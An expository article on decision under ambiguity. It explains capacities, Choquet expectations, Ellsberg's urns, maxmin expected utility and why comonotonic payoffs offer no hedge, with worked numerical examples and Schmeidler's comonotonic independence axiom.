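# Comonotonicity and the limits of hedging across time

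## Capacities, Choquet expectations and discounted payments

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses among options whose outcomes depend on facts the agent does not know. The payoffs of two such options are comonotonic when no change in the facts makes one better and the other worse. Shares in two airlines come close to this, since higher fuel prices hurt both. Shares in an airline and an oil producer are not comonotonic, because the oil shares can gain when higher fuel prices hurt the airline. Holding both is a hedge, and it is worth more to the agent than the sum of its parts because gains on one can offset some of the losses on the other.

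The notion became important in economics through David Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), which set out a theory for agents who cannot put a probability on every event. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2024), in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, credit that theory and one companion article with opening the field of decision under ambiguity, meaning choice when probabilities are unknown. Later authors applied the idea to payments that arrive at different dates, where it bears on whether an agent can protect herself against an uncertainty by having it pay off one way this year and the other way next year.

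### Ellsberg's urns

A simple choice shows the trouble with probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a ratio you know nothing about. Urn II holds 50 red balls and 50 black. You choose an urn and bet on a colour. You win $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn has that colour, and nothing otherwise.

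Most people do not care which colour they bet on, in either urn. But most prefer Urn II to Urn I, both when betting on red and when betting on black. A small minority prefers Urn I in both cases. Ellsberg had collected the answers informally, but laboratory experimenters have since found the majority pattern many times.

No single set of probabilities fits the majority's choices. Let p be the agent's probability of red from Urn I and q the probability of red from Urn II. The prizes are the same in every bet, so a preference can only reflect a better chance of winning. Preferring red from Urn II then means that q is greater than p, but preferring black from Urn II means that 1 − q is greater than 1 − p, and so q is less than p. The minority's choices lead to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

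Someone can be indifferent between betting on red and on black in Urn I without thinking the two equally likely, as Ellsberg warned. An agent who looks only at the worst outcome of each bet would be indifferent without having assigned any probabilities.

### Weights that need not add up

A state is a complete description of how the uncertainty turns out. If someone draws a ball from each urn, a state gives the colour of both balls, so there are four states. An event is a set of states. For example, "red from Urn I" contains the two states in which the ball from Urn I is red. An act assigns an outcome to each state, and a bet is a simple example. To keep the arithmetic simple, the payoffs in the examples below are in units of utility, which measure how much the agent values an outcome.

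A capacity v assigns a weight to each event. It assigns 0 to the event that contains no states and 1 to the event that contains every state, and the weight never falls when states are added to an event. A capacity is additive if the weight of the union of any two events that cannot both happen is the sum of their separate weights. Probabilities are additive capacities, but capacities in general need not be additive.

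Let A be the event "red from Urn I", and suppose that v(A) = v(not A) = 0.4. One of the two must happen, but their weights add up to only 0.8. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe such a gap as a residue that the agent, so to speak, does not know how to allocate. If the agent gives each colour in Urn II a weight of 0.5, Urn II is the better choice whether the bet is on red or black, which removes the contradiction.

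A capacity is convex if, for all events A and B,

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

A probability always satisfies this with equality. A convex capacity can assign the union of two disjoint events more than the sum of their separate values, but never less. The capacity just given for Urn I satisfies the inequality because the union of A and its complement has capacity 1, their intersection has capacity 0, and the right-hand side is only 0.8.

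The core of a capacity is the set of probabilities that give every event at least the weight the capacity gives it. For Urn I, A and not A must each have a probability of at least 0.4, so the core is every probability of A from 0.4 to 0.6. The core would be empty if an agent gave each colour a weight of 0.6, because no probability can give both colours at least 0.6.

### Taking an expectation by rank

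When weights do not sum to 1, multiplying each payoff by the weight of the event on which it occurs and adding the results can rank payoffs wrongly. Suppose A and its complement each have weight 0.4. A bet that pays 5 on A and 4 otherwise then gets a value of 3.6, while a sure payment of 4, which occurs on an event of weight 1, gets 4, even though the bet never pays less than 4. Machina and Siniscalchi give an example in which the method overvalues the uncertain payoffs: three states each have weight one half, so payoffs of 7, 8 and 9 get a value of 12, while a sure payment of 10 gets only 10.

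The Choquet expectation avoids this by weighting states according to the order of their payoffs. It is named after Gustave Choquet, who developed the theory of capacities in the 1950s. In *Nonmonotonic Choquet integrals*, De Waegenaere and Wakker (2001) rank the states from the best payoff to the worst and give each state a decision weight equal to the increase in v when that state joins all the better ones. The expectation is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its decision weight. Together, the increases take v from 0 to 1, so the decision weights sum to 1.

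Suppose a bet pays 10 if A occurs and 4 otherwise. A has the higher payoff, so its weight is v(A) = 0.4. The capacity of A and not A together is 1, so the weight on not A is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The Choquet expectation is therefore 10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.4. The bet can also be treated as a sure 4 plus a bonus of 6 if A occurs, which gives the same value, 4 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.4.

Reversing the bet, so that it pays 4 on A and 10 otherwise, moves A to the bottom of the ranking and raises its decision weight from 0.4 to 0.6, although the capacity is unchanged. The unallocated 0.2 goes to whichever colour has the lower payoff. A Choquet agent differs from one with ordinary probabilities because its decision weights depend on rank.

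A payoff in the middle of the ranking works the same way, as another of Ellsberg's examples shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Machina and Siniscalchi consider this capacity for it:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| red | 1/3 |
| black | 1/6 |
| yellow | 1/6 |
| red or black | 1/2 |
| red or yellow | 1/2 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 |

An act pays 12 on red, 6 on black and nothing on yellow. Red gets a decision weight of 1/3. Adding black raises v from 1/3 to 1/2, so black gets 1/6, and yellow gets the remaining 1/2. The Choquet expectation is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The capacity also fits people's typical choices with this urn, which are to bet on red rather than black (1/3 against 1/6) but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/2).

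For acts with any number of payoffs, the Choquet expectation of f is an integral:

∫ f dv = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of v(f ≥ t) dt + ∫ from −∞ to 0 of [v(f ≥ t) − 1] dt.

Here v(f ≥ t) is the weight of the event that the act pays t or more. In the bet on A, that event is certain for every t up to 4, which contributes 4. Between 4 and 10 the event is A, which contributes 6 × 0.4, and above 10 it is empty and contributes nothing. The part of the formula for t below zero deals with losses and is zero here.

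### The lowest expectation over a set of probabilities

The agent can also reach 6.4 by a different method, computing the ordinary expectation of the bet under every probability in the core and keeping the lowest. If A has probability p, the expectation is 4 + 6p. In the core, p runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so the lowest expectation is 6.4, at p = 0.4.

Schmeidler (1986), in *Integral representation without additivity*, proved that for a convex capacity the Choquet expectation of any act equals its lowest expectation over the core. A probability in the core gives every event at least the weight that v gives it, including every event of the form "the act pays t or more". Both expectations integrate these weights over t, so no probability in the core can give a lower expectation than the Choquet expectation. The decision weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a probability, and the act's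 expectation under it is the Choquet expectation by construction. Convexity guarantees that this probability lies in the core, so the lower bound is attained.

De Waegenaere and Wakker also state the converse, that if the core is non-empty and the equality holds for every act, the capacity must be convex. The result does not cover an agent with weights of 0.6 on each colour. She values the bet on A at 4 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6 and, like Ellsberg's minority, would rather bet on the unknown urn than on the known one.

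One can also start from the set of probabilities and leave capacities out. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that an agent with too little information to settle on one probability keeps a set C of them and values an act f by

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u is the agent's utility and E_P is the ordinary expectation under P. This is maxmin expected utility: the agent picks the act whose minimum is highest. In the version published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on the agent's preferences, and showed that those preferences determine C uniquely unless the agent is indifferent among all acts. (The set has to be closed and convex, so that it contains every average of its members.)

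When C is the core of a convex capacity, maxmin expected utility and the Choquet expectation of utility give every act the same value. For other sets C, the two values can differ. Suppose one forecaster gives three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, another gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the agent's set C contains both forecasts and all their weighted averages. An act pays 5 in state 1, 10 in state 2 and nothing in state 3. Its expectation is 5.5 under the first forecast and 5 under the second, so its maxmin value is 5.

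Suppose we summarise C by a capacity that gives each event its lowest probability in C. State 2 gets 0.3, and "state 1 or state 2" gets 0.6. The Choquet expectation is 10 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.5, which is too low. The capacity is convex, but its core is larger than C. For example, the core contains the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which match neither forecast nor any average of the two. The capacity records the lowest probability of each event separately, so it loses the fact that the forecaster who thinks state 2 less likely also thinks state 3 less likely.

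Choquet expectations with convex capacities are a strict special case of maxmin expected utility. Capacities need not be convex, so this does not hold for Choquet expectations in general.

### Payments at different dates

None of this has involved time yet. A stream is a sequence of payments at dates 0, 1, 2 and so on, and under uncertainty an act can give a whole stream in each state. The standard way to value such an act h is discounted expected utility, which Bastianello and Faro (2022), in *Choquet expected discounted utility*, write as

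V(h) = Σ β^t E_P[u(h_t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here h_t is the uncertain payment at date t, P is an ordinary probability, and β is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a payment once for each period of delay. For a firm that faces an interest rate r, a natural choice is β = 1/(1 + r). A constant β is the benchmark, though real people may well discount less regularly. The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the classic axioms for constant discounting in the case without uncertainty.

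The formula takes the expectation one date at a time. Let β = 0.9 and let A have probability one half. The first stream pays 10 on A at date 1 and 10 on A again at date 2. The second pays 10 on A at date 1 and 10 on not A at date 2. Each payment has an expectation of 5, so both streams are worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.55. The first stream is much riskier, with a discounted total of 17.1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise, while the second totals 9 if A occurs and 8.1 otherwise. An agent who follows discounted expected utility is still indifferent between them.

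"Timing" can mean the date a payment arrives or the date the uncertainty behind it resolves. Suppose someone tosses a coin on Monday and pays the winner on Friday. Moving the toss to Thursday changes when the agent learns the result but not when the payment arrives, while moving the payment to the following week changes only the payment date. Bastianello and Faro require only that a payment not depend on anything still unresolved when it arrives, so it can arrive long after the uncertainty resolves but not before. Any axiom about delay has to specify which dates move. Bastianello and Faro postpone the payments and hold the resolution fixed, while some other authors postpone both. In the formula for discounted expected utility, t refers only to payment dates, so an agent who makes all her choices at the start has no reason to care whether the toss is on Monday or Thursday.

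## Comonotonic payoffs and why they offer no hedge

Discounted expected utility ignores whether bets at different dates offset each other. To define exactly when two payoffs offset each other, it helps to start with payoffs that arrive at the same time.

Let X(s) be what the payoff X gives in state s, and likewise for Y. X and Y are comonotonic if

(X(s) − X(s′))(Y(s) − Y(s′)) ≥ 0 for every pair of states s and s′.

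The product is negative only if X is higher in one of the two states and Y is higher in the other. If either payoff is the same in both states, the product is zero and the condition holds.

A share and a call option on it are a standard example of comonotonic payoffs. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2022) gives this example and one from insurance. The call is a right to buy the share at a fixed price. It pays nothing if the share ends below that price and the difference otherwise, so a higher share price never makes the call worth less. In the insurance example, one insurer covers the first million of a loss and another covers the second million. A bigger loss never reduces what either insurer pays.

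Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya had a theorem about "similarly ordered" functions in 1934, before the idea was used in economics. Deelstra, Dhaene and Vanmaele (2009) write in *An overview of comonotonicity and its applications in finance and insurance* that "comonotonic" is short for "common monotonic". They add that an investor who owns several comonotonic assets can never have a hedge, because none of the assets moves against the others. The same is true of an investor who has sold them all. But an investor who owns a share and has sold a call on it does have a hedge, since a rise in the share price brings a gain on the share and possibly a loss on the call.

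### One ranking of the states

If there are finitely many states, two payoffs X and Y are comonotonic exactly when they share a ranking of the states from best to worst. To find the ranking for comonotonic payoffs, list the states from the highest total X + Y to the lowest. If X rose at some step down the list, Y would have to fall by at least as much to keep the total from rising. The product of the two changes would then be negative, which comonotonicity rules out. The same argument applies to Y, so neither payoff ever rises down the list. Conversely, if X and Y share a ranking, both pay at least as much in a higher-ranked state as in a lower one, so the product is never negative.

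The same argument shows that X and Y are both non-decreasing functions of a third variable, their total. Wang and Zitikis (2018), in *Weak comonotonicity*, credit this choice of variable to Dieter Denneberg. It also works for infinitely many states. In practice, another variable is often more natural, such as the share price in the option example or the size of the loss in the insurance example.

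The form of comonotonicity that matters most for Choquet expectations uses events such as "X pays at least 5", called the upper sets of X. If X and Y share a ranking of the states, every upper set of either payoff consists of the states from the top of the ranking down to some point. The upper sets are therefore nested, meaning that one of any two contains the other. If instead X is higher in s than in s′ and Y is higher in s′ than in s, the event "X pays at least X(s)" contains s but not s′, while "Y pays at least Y(s′)" contains s′ but not s, so neither contains the other.

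Comonotonicity depends only on the order of the payoffs, so payoffs that are comonotonic in money are also comonotonic in utility, as long as more money never means less utility. The sums below are still sums of utilities, because two amounts of money that arrive together can have a joint utility quite different from the sum of their separate utilities, even for an agent with ordinary probabilities.

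A constant payoff is comonotonic with every other payoff, because one factor in the product is always zero. Comonotonicity is therefore not transitive. A bet on red is comonotonic with a sure payment, and so is a bet on black, but the two bets are not comonotonic with each other.

Comonotonicity can fail to be transitive even when none of the payoffs is constant. Here (0, 1, 2) means a payoff of 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 2 in state 3. Both (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) are comonotonic with a third payoff, (0, 1, 1), which is the same in states 2 and 3 and so agrees with either order. But they are not comonotonic with each other, because they rank states 2 and 3 in opposite orders. This can happen only when the third payoff has ties. If it is different in every state, any two payoffs comonotonic with it must follow its ranking, so they are comonotonic with each other.

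X and Y are anticomonotonic if X and −Y are comonotonic, which means that X and Y never move in the same direction. A share and a put option on it, the right to sell the share at a fixed price, are anticomonotonic. So are bets on red and on black from the same urn. Principi and colleagues note that a constant is both comonotonic and anticomonotonic with every payoff. Only pairs that include a constant can be both. Many pairs are neither, such as (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). Both are lowest in state 1, but from state 2 to state 3 the first rises and the second falls.

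### Correlation and what it leaves out

Comonotonicity is related to positive correlation but, unlike correlation, can be defined without a probability.

The covariance of X and Y under a probability P is E_P[XY] − E_P[X]E_P[Y]. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and it has the same sign. To connect covariance with the definition of comonotonicity, draw two states s and s′ independently from P and multiply out the product:

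X(s)Y(s) + X(s′)Y(s′) − X(s)Y(s′) − X(s′)Y(s).

The two terms with a plus sign each have expectation E_P[XY]. In the terms with a minus sign, X and Y come from independent draws, so each has expectation E_P[X]E_P[Y]. Altogether,

2 Cov_P(X, Y) = Σ P(s)P(s′)(X(s) − X(s′))(Y(s) − Y(s′)), summed over all s and s′.

If X and Y are comonotonic, no term in the sum is negative, so the covariance is at least zero whatever P is. If they are not comonotonic, there are two states for which the product is negative. If P gives each of these states a probability of one half, the covariance is a quarter of that product and therefore negative. So on a finite state space, two payoffs are comonotonic exactly when their covariance is non-negative under every probability.

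Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2018), in *Commutativity, Comonotonicity, and Choquet Integration of Self-adjoint Operators*, state this result for bounded payoffs on any state space and note that other authors often credit an early version to Chebyshev. They use it to extend comonotonicity to quantum mechanics, where observable quantities have covariances but are not functions on a set of states, so the product condition cannot be applied.

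An example from Wang and Zitikis shows that the sign of a covariance can depend on the probability distribution. Between 0 and π, the sine rises and then falls, while the cosine falls throughout. The covariance of the two is negative for a point drawn uniformly from the left half of that interval, positive for one drawn from the right half, and zero for one drawn from the whole interval. Someone who does not know which of these ranges the point will come from cannot tell whether the sine and cosine are positively correlated, but can tell that they are not comonotonic over the whole interval.

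Comonotonicity suits agents who cannot settle on a probability, because comonotonic payoffs cannot be negatively correlated under any beliefs. An ordinary positive correlation might vanish if the agent changed her mind about the odds.

Comonotonic payoffs need not be strongly correlated. Deelstra and colleagues report that perfect positive correlation implies comonotonicity but not the reverse. The lecture slides *Dependence modeling with copulas Part II* (2022) give the example of e^Z and e^(σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable and σ is positive. Both rise with Z, so they are comonotonic for every σ, but when σ is 4 their correlation is only about 0.014. Correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and this relationship is far from straight.

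As Deelstra and colleagues describe, when each payoff has a known, fixed probability distribution, the total is most variable if the payoffs are comonotonic. Comonotonic payoffs are therefore the extreme case of leverage, in which payoffs reinforce each other. Suppose X and Y each pay 10 or nothing with equal chances. If both pay on heads of the same coin, the total is 20 or 0. If they depend on separate coins, the total is 10 half of the time and otherwise 20 or 0. If one pays on heads and the other on tails of the same coin, the total is always 10. The expected total is 10 in all three cases, but the spread differs.

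### Why comonotonic values add up

One might expect an agent who dislikes uncertainty to penalise leverage, and to value two comonotonic payoffs together at less than the sum of their separate values. A Choquet agent does not. Write V(X) for the Choquet expectation of X. Then for any capacity, convex or not,

V(X + Y) = V(X) + V(Y) whenever X and Y are comonotonic.

This property is comonotonic additivity. To prove it for finitely many states, list the states in the shared ranking, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, from best to worst. The decision weight of sᵢ is then

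πᵢ = v(s₁, …, sᵢ) − v(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

These weights depend on the ranking and on nothing else about the payoffs. X and Y have the same ranking, so they have the same weights. Their total also has that ranking, because the sum of two payoffs that never rise along the list never rises either. Therefore

V(X + Y) = Σ πᵢ(X(sᵢ) + Y(sᵢ)) = Σ πᵢX(sᵢ) + Σ πᵢY(sᵢ) = V(X) + V(Y).

If X pays the same in two neighbouring states, those states can be ranked in either order. The order used in the proof doesn't affect the weighted value of X, because swapping the two states changes only how their combined weight is divided between them.

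In Ellsberg's unknown urn, red and black each have a weight of 0.4, and a payoff X of 10 on red and 4 on black is worth 6.4. A second payoff Y, of 5 on red and nothing on black, is worth 2. Together they pay 15 on red and 4 on black, which is worth 4 + 11 × 0.4 = 8.4, the sum of their separate values.

Now let the 5 come on black instead. The bet alone is still worth 2, but the total pays 10 on red and 9 on black, which is worth 9 + 1 × 0.4 = 9.4. This is 1 more than X and the bet are worth separately. When the agent values the bet alone, black is the better colour and gets a weight of only 0.4. In the total, black is still the worse colour, because X pays 6 less on black than on red and the bet adds only 5. Black therefore gets a weight of 0.6, and the 5 contributes 3 instead of 2. Hedging adds value because the agent gives the same 5 more weight when it comes in a state where she is otherwise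 worse off.

With comonotonic payoffs, the weights cannot shift in this way. Leverage does make the total vary more across the states than either part. But the agent already accounted for this when she valued each part separately, because she put the heavier weights on that part's bad states, and both parts have the same bad states.

Wakker (1989), in *Comonotonic Additivity for Choquet Integrals*, gives a similar proof that covers infinitely many states. It starts from the upper sets of X and Y, which are nested. Additivity constrains the values assigned to events that do not overlap, and nested events overlap as much as they can, so some additive probability agrees with v on all these sets. The Choquet expectation uses v only on upper sets, so it equals the ordinary expectation under that probability, which is additive.

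(Wakker believed in 1989 that nobody had yet published the result in full generality. Schmeidler had in fact proved it in a remark in his 1986 article, but had also credited it to an earlier author whose version was narrower. Wakker withdrew the paper in 1990 and later made it available because people kept asking for it.)

A Choquet agent therefore behaves as if she had an ordinary probability when she faces comonotonic payoffs. She needs a different probability only for payoffs with a different ranking of the states. A sure payment c is comonotonic with every payoff, so adding it to X raises the value by c. Doubling a payoff doubles its value. Additivity also extends to any number of payoffs if every pair is comonotonic, because the sum of some of them is then comonotonic with each of the others.

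### Which agents satisfy comonotonic additivity

Suppose an agent uses a rule V that assigns a value to every bounded payoff, never assigns a lower value when a payoff rises, and assigns 1 to a sure payment of 1. Schmeidler showed that if V satisfies comonotonic additivity, it must be the Choquet expectation for exactly one capacity.

For finitely many states the proof is short. The value that V gives to a bet paying 1 if E occurs defines a capacity, v(E). In the three-colour urn from before, the act that pays 12 on red, 6 on black and nothing on yellow is the sum of two bets, one paying 6 on red and the other paying 6 on "red or black". The events are nested, so the bets are comonotonic, and the value of the act must be 6 × v(red) + 6 × v(red or black). With v(red) = 1/3 and v(red or black) = 1/2, this is 5, the same as the Choquet expectation.

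Any payoff can be split into steps like this, each a bet on an event that contains the one before, plus a sure amount if some payoffs are negative. (Additivity gives the value of whole-number and fractional multiples of a bet, and the condition that V never falls gives the value of all other multiples.) *A note on comonotonic additivity* (2009) makes the same point in general: comonotonic additivity amounts to additivity on chains of sets, which are families of nested events.

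De Waegenaere and Wakker give a version that lets a higher payoff have a lower value. For finitely many states, V is continuous and satisfies comonotonic additivity exactly when it is a signed Choquet integral, which is like a Choquet expectation but allows negative decision weights. Their motivating example was income over time, with dates in place of states. Some people dislike pay cuts so much that they prefer a rising wage to a falling one that pays at least as much at every date, and only a negative weight can represent this preference.

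Outside the Choquet family, comonotonic payoffs can interact. For example, a maxmin agent can gain by combining them if her set of probabilities is not the core of a convex capacity.

### Everything else is at least as good together

Comonotonic additivity holds for all capacities, but what happens to other pairs depends on the agent. If the capacity is convex, then

V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y) for all payoffs X and Y.

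V(X + Y) is at least V(X) + V(Y) because V(X) is the lowest expectation of X over the core. Let P be a probability in the core that gives X + Y its lowest expectation, so V(X + Y) = E_P[X] + E_P[Y]. P need not be the worst probability for X alone or for Y alone, so E_P[X] is at least V(X) and E_P[Y] is at least V(Y).

The inequality holds for all pairs only if the capacity is convex, as De Waegenaere and Wakker also state. To see why, let X be a bet of 1 on A and Y a bet of 1 on B. Together they pay 1 if either event occurs and another 1 if both do. This equals a bet on "A or B" plus a bet on "A and B". These two events are nested, so the total is worth v(A or B) + v(A and B). Separately, the bets are worth v(A) + v(B). The inequality therefore requires v(A or B) + v(A and B) to be at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B, which is the definition of convexity.

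In the 1950s, Choquet made a more general claim about a wide class of ways to integrate. His proof covered only a rather narrow special case, according to König's *The (Sub/Super)Additivity Assertion of Choquet* (2003).

An agent whose capacity is not convex may lose value by combining payoffs. Ellsberg's minority, with a weight of 0.6 on each colour, would value a bet of 1 on red and a bet of 1 on black at 0.6 each. Together the bets pay 1 for certain, which is worth less than the 1.2 they are worth separately. Offsetting one bet with the other therefore reduces their total value, while doubling a bet on red still doubles its value.

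Value-at-risk at the 95% level, a common measure of risk in banking, ignores any loss that occurs with a probability below 5%. Suppose two borrowers each default with a probability of 4%, independently. A loan to either one has a value-at-risk of zero, and so does a loan of twice the size to the same borrower. But if the bank lends to both, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, and value-at-risk is positive. By this measure, lending to two borrowers is riskier than lending all the money to one. The corresponding capacity gives a weight of 1 to events with a probability of at least 95% and a weight of 0 to all others. Each borrower's repayment has a weight of 1, but repayment by both has a weight of 0, which convexity rules out. Wang and Zitikis contrast value-at-risk with expected shortfall, which averages value-at-risk beyond the chosen level. For payoffs with given distributions,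 the expected shortfall of their sum is always highest when they are comonotonic.

### A hedge between positively correlated payoffs

The sign of the correlation between two payoffs does not determine whether an agent with a convex capacity gains from combining them, and an example with three states is enough to show this.

Let the weight of an event be the square of the fraction of states in it:

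v(E) = (number of states in E / 3)².

Suppose a convex capacity on three states assigns a weight of 1/9 to any single state, 4/9 to any pair, and 1 to all three together. Let the payoffs across these states be X = (0, 1, 2) and Y = (0, 2, 1). If the states are equally likely, each payoff has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/3, and their covariance is 1/3, so their correlation is 0.5.

For X, the best state gets a decision weight of 1/9, the middle one 3/9 and the worst 5/9. So V(X) = 2 × 1/9 + 1 × 3/9 = 5/9. Y has the same payoffs in a different order, and the capacity treats all states alike, so V(Y) is also 5/9. The total X + Y is (0, 3, 3), which pays 3 in state 2 or state 3, so it is worth 3 × 4/9 = 12/9.

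| Payoff | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Choquet expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5/9 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5/9 |
| X + X | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10/9 |
| X + Y | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12/9 |

Two copies of X are worth twice as much as one, as comonotonic additivity requires. X and Y together are worth 2/9 more than the sum of their separate values, so they hedge each other even though they are positively correlated.

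The 2/9 comes from the parts of X and Y that differ. X is (0, 1, 1) plus a bet that pays 1 in state 3, and Y is (0, 1, 1) plus a bet that pays 1 in state 2. The shared (0, 1, 1) produces most of the correlation but no hedge. The two bets are worth 1/9 each on their own, but together they pay 1 in either state and are worth 4/9, which is 2/9 more than the sum of their separate values.

Increasing the part that two payoffs share raises their correlation without changing the hedge, so no correlation threshold below 1 would rule out a hedge. For example, with X = (0, 10, 11) and Y = (0, 11, 10), the correlation is about 0.986, but X + Y is still worth 2/9 more than X and Y valued separately.

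Checking the covariance under every probability the agent takes seriously does not help either. In the original example, the core contains the probabilities that give each state at least 1/9 and each pair of states at least 4/9. The covariance of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) is non-negative under all of them, because it can be negative only when state 1 has a probability below 1/9. The agent could therefore be sure that the payoffs were not negatively correlated and still gain by holding both.

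Combining X and Y provides a hedge only if no single probability in the core is the worst for both. The worst probability for X assigns 3/9 to state 2 and 1/9 to state 3, while the worst for Y assigns 1/9 to state 2 and 3/9 to state 3. If X and Y were comonotonic, one probability would be the worst for both, and combining them would provide no hedge.

For this agent, every pair that is not comonotonic is a hedge. Such a pair has an upper set A of X and an upper set B of Y with neither containing the other, and the agent's convexity inequality is strict for such events. If one probability were the worst for both payoffs, it would equal v on A and on B. Its values for "A or B" and "A and B" would then add up to v(A) + v(B), which is less than their sum under v, so it could not be in the core.

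## Restricting the independence axiom to comonotonic acts

An observer can see an agent's choices but not her capacity, so decision theorists look for axioms, or conditions on choices, under which she must behave as if she used a Choquet expectation. The most important of these axioms concerns mixing each of two acts with a third.

### Mixing acts

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed a setting in which an act gives a lottery with known probabilities in each state. If the ball is red, for example, the agent might get a ticket with a 30% chance of winning a car. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) explain in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* that this setting lets us derive subjective probabilities from choices with a finite number of states, whereas Leonard Savage's 1954 method needed infinitely many.

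Lotteries also make it possible to mix acts. For α between 0 and 1, the mixture αf + (1 − α)h gives, in each state, the outcome of f with probability α and the outcome of h with probability 1 − α. The agent is assumed to value lotteries by expected utility, because their probabilities are known. The utility of the mixture in each state is then the weighted average of the utilities of f and h. An equal mixture of two acts has half the sum of their utilities in every state, so whatever holds for sums of payoffs carries over to mixtures.

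The independence axiom requires that, for all acts f, g and h and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

if f is at least as good as g, then αf + (1 − α)h is at least as good as αg + (1 − α)h.

The argument for the independence axiom is simple. Suppose you choose between a mixture of f and h and a mixture of g and h, and a coin decides which act in the mixture you get. If the coin lands tails, you get h whichever mixture you chose. Your choice matters only if it lands heads, and then it is a choice between f and g.

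Now take Ellsberg's unknown urn, with a weight of 0.4 on each colour. Let f be a bet on red, and let g and h be the same bet on black.

| Act | Red | Black | Choquet expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| g | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| h | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| half f, half h | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| half g, half h | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The agent is indifferent between f and g, so by the axiom (applied in both directions) she should be indifferent between mixing h with f and mixing h with g. But she prefers mixing h with f, because it gives her an even chance of the prize whichever colour comes up, which is as good as a bet on the urn with 50 balls of each colour. Mixing h with g leaves her with the bet on black she already had.

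Schmeidler made the preference for such mixtures a separate axiom, called uncertainty aversion. Under this axiom, if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. A Choquet agent satisfies it if and only if their capacity is convex.

### Schmeidler's axiom and theorem

If hedging causes the violations of independence, one can keep the axiom for cases where there is nothing to hedge. *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* does this with comonotonic independence, which requires the implication only when f, g and h are pairwise comonotonic. Since outcomes are now lotteries, which acts are comonotonic depends on how the agent ranks those lotteries. The bets on red and black are not comonotonic, so the axiom does not apply to the table above.

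The acts f and g must each be comonotonic with h, because the agent mixes each of them with h. Wakker (1990) points out in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity* that it makes no difference whether f and g are comonotonic with each other.

Asano and Kojima (2013), in *An Axiomatization of Choquet Expected Utility with Cominimum Independence*, restate Schmeidler's theorem with five axioms: weak order, continuity, monotonicity, nondegeneracy and comonotonic independence. An agent's preferences satisfy all five exactly when there are a capacity v and a utility u for lotteries such that

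f is at least as good as g if and only if ∫ u(f(s)) dv(s) ≥ ∫ u(g(s)) dv(s).

The capacity is unique, and u is unique once one has chosen its zero and its unit.

Constant acts give the same lottery in every state. Any two constant acts are comonotonic, so for them comonotonic independence is the full independence axiom. Weak order means that the agent can compare any two acts and that her comparisons are transitive. Continuity means that if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse, so no outcome is infinitely good or bad. These three axioms give her an expected utility u over lotteries, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

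Monotonicity extends this to other acts by requiring that an act be at least as good as another if it gives at least as good a lottery in every state. Every act is then no better than its best lottery and no worse than its worst, and some mixture of those two is as good as the act. This mixture is the certainty equivalent of the act f, and its utility can serve as the act's value V(f). Monotonicity also guarantees that the weight of an event never falls as the event grows. Nondegeneracy only excludes an agent who is indifferent among all acts, whose choices would fit any capacity.

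Comonotonic independence then comes in a second time. Let f and h be comonotonic, with certainty equivalents x and y. In the mixture αf + (1 − α)h, the agent may replace f by x, because the constant x is comonotonic with everything. By the same axiom she may then replace h by y. The original mixture is therefore as good as αx + (1 − α)y, and

V(αf + (1 − α)h) = αV(f) + (1 − α)V(h).

This is comonotonic additivity in terms of mixtures, and by Schmeidler's earlier theorem only a Choquet expectation has that property.

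With full independence the agent could make these replacements for any f and h. V would then be additive for all pairs and v would be an ordinary probability, which is Anscombe and Aumann's result. Everything that separates the Choquet agent from the expected-utility agent comes from the pairs that Schmeidler's axiom leaves out. (Bastianello and Faro later restricted an axiom about delayed payments in the same way.)

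### Weaker and stronger restrictions

Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin theory uses a weaker axiom, certainty independence, which requires the implication only when h is constant. Mixing in a constant shrinks the differences between states in f and in g by the same factor, so it cannot hedge one and not the other. Karni and colleagues reason that a constant act does not depend on the state, so not knowing how likely the states are should not affect its value. Together with uncertainty aversion and the standard axioms, certainty independence gives maxmin expected utility.

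The weaker axiom lets an agent gain from mixing even comonotonic acts. In the earlier example with two forecasters, the act paying 5, 10 and 0 in the three states had a maxmin value of 5 but a Choquet expectation of only 4.5. That act is an equal mixture of two comonotonic bets, one paying 10 on state 2 and the other paying 10 on "state 1 or state 2". The first bet has a maxmin value of 3, given by the first forecast, and the second has a maxmin value of 6, given by the second forecast. These average 4.5, so the maxmin agent gains 0.5 by mixing the bets, because each does worst under a different forecast. Mixing them hedges against trusting the wrong forecaster, even though the bets never offset each other across states.

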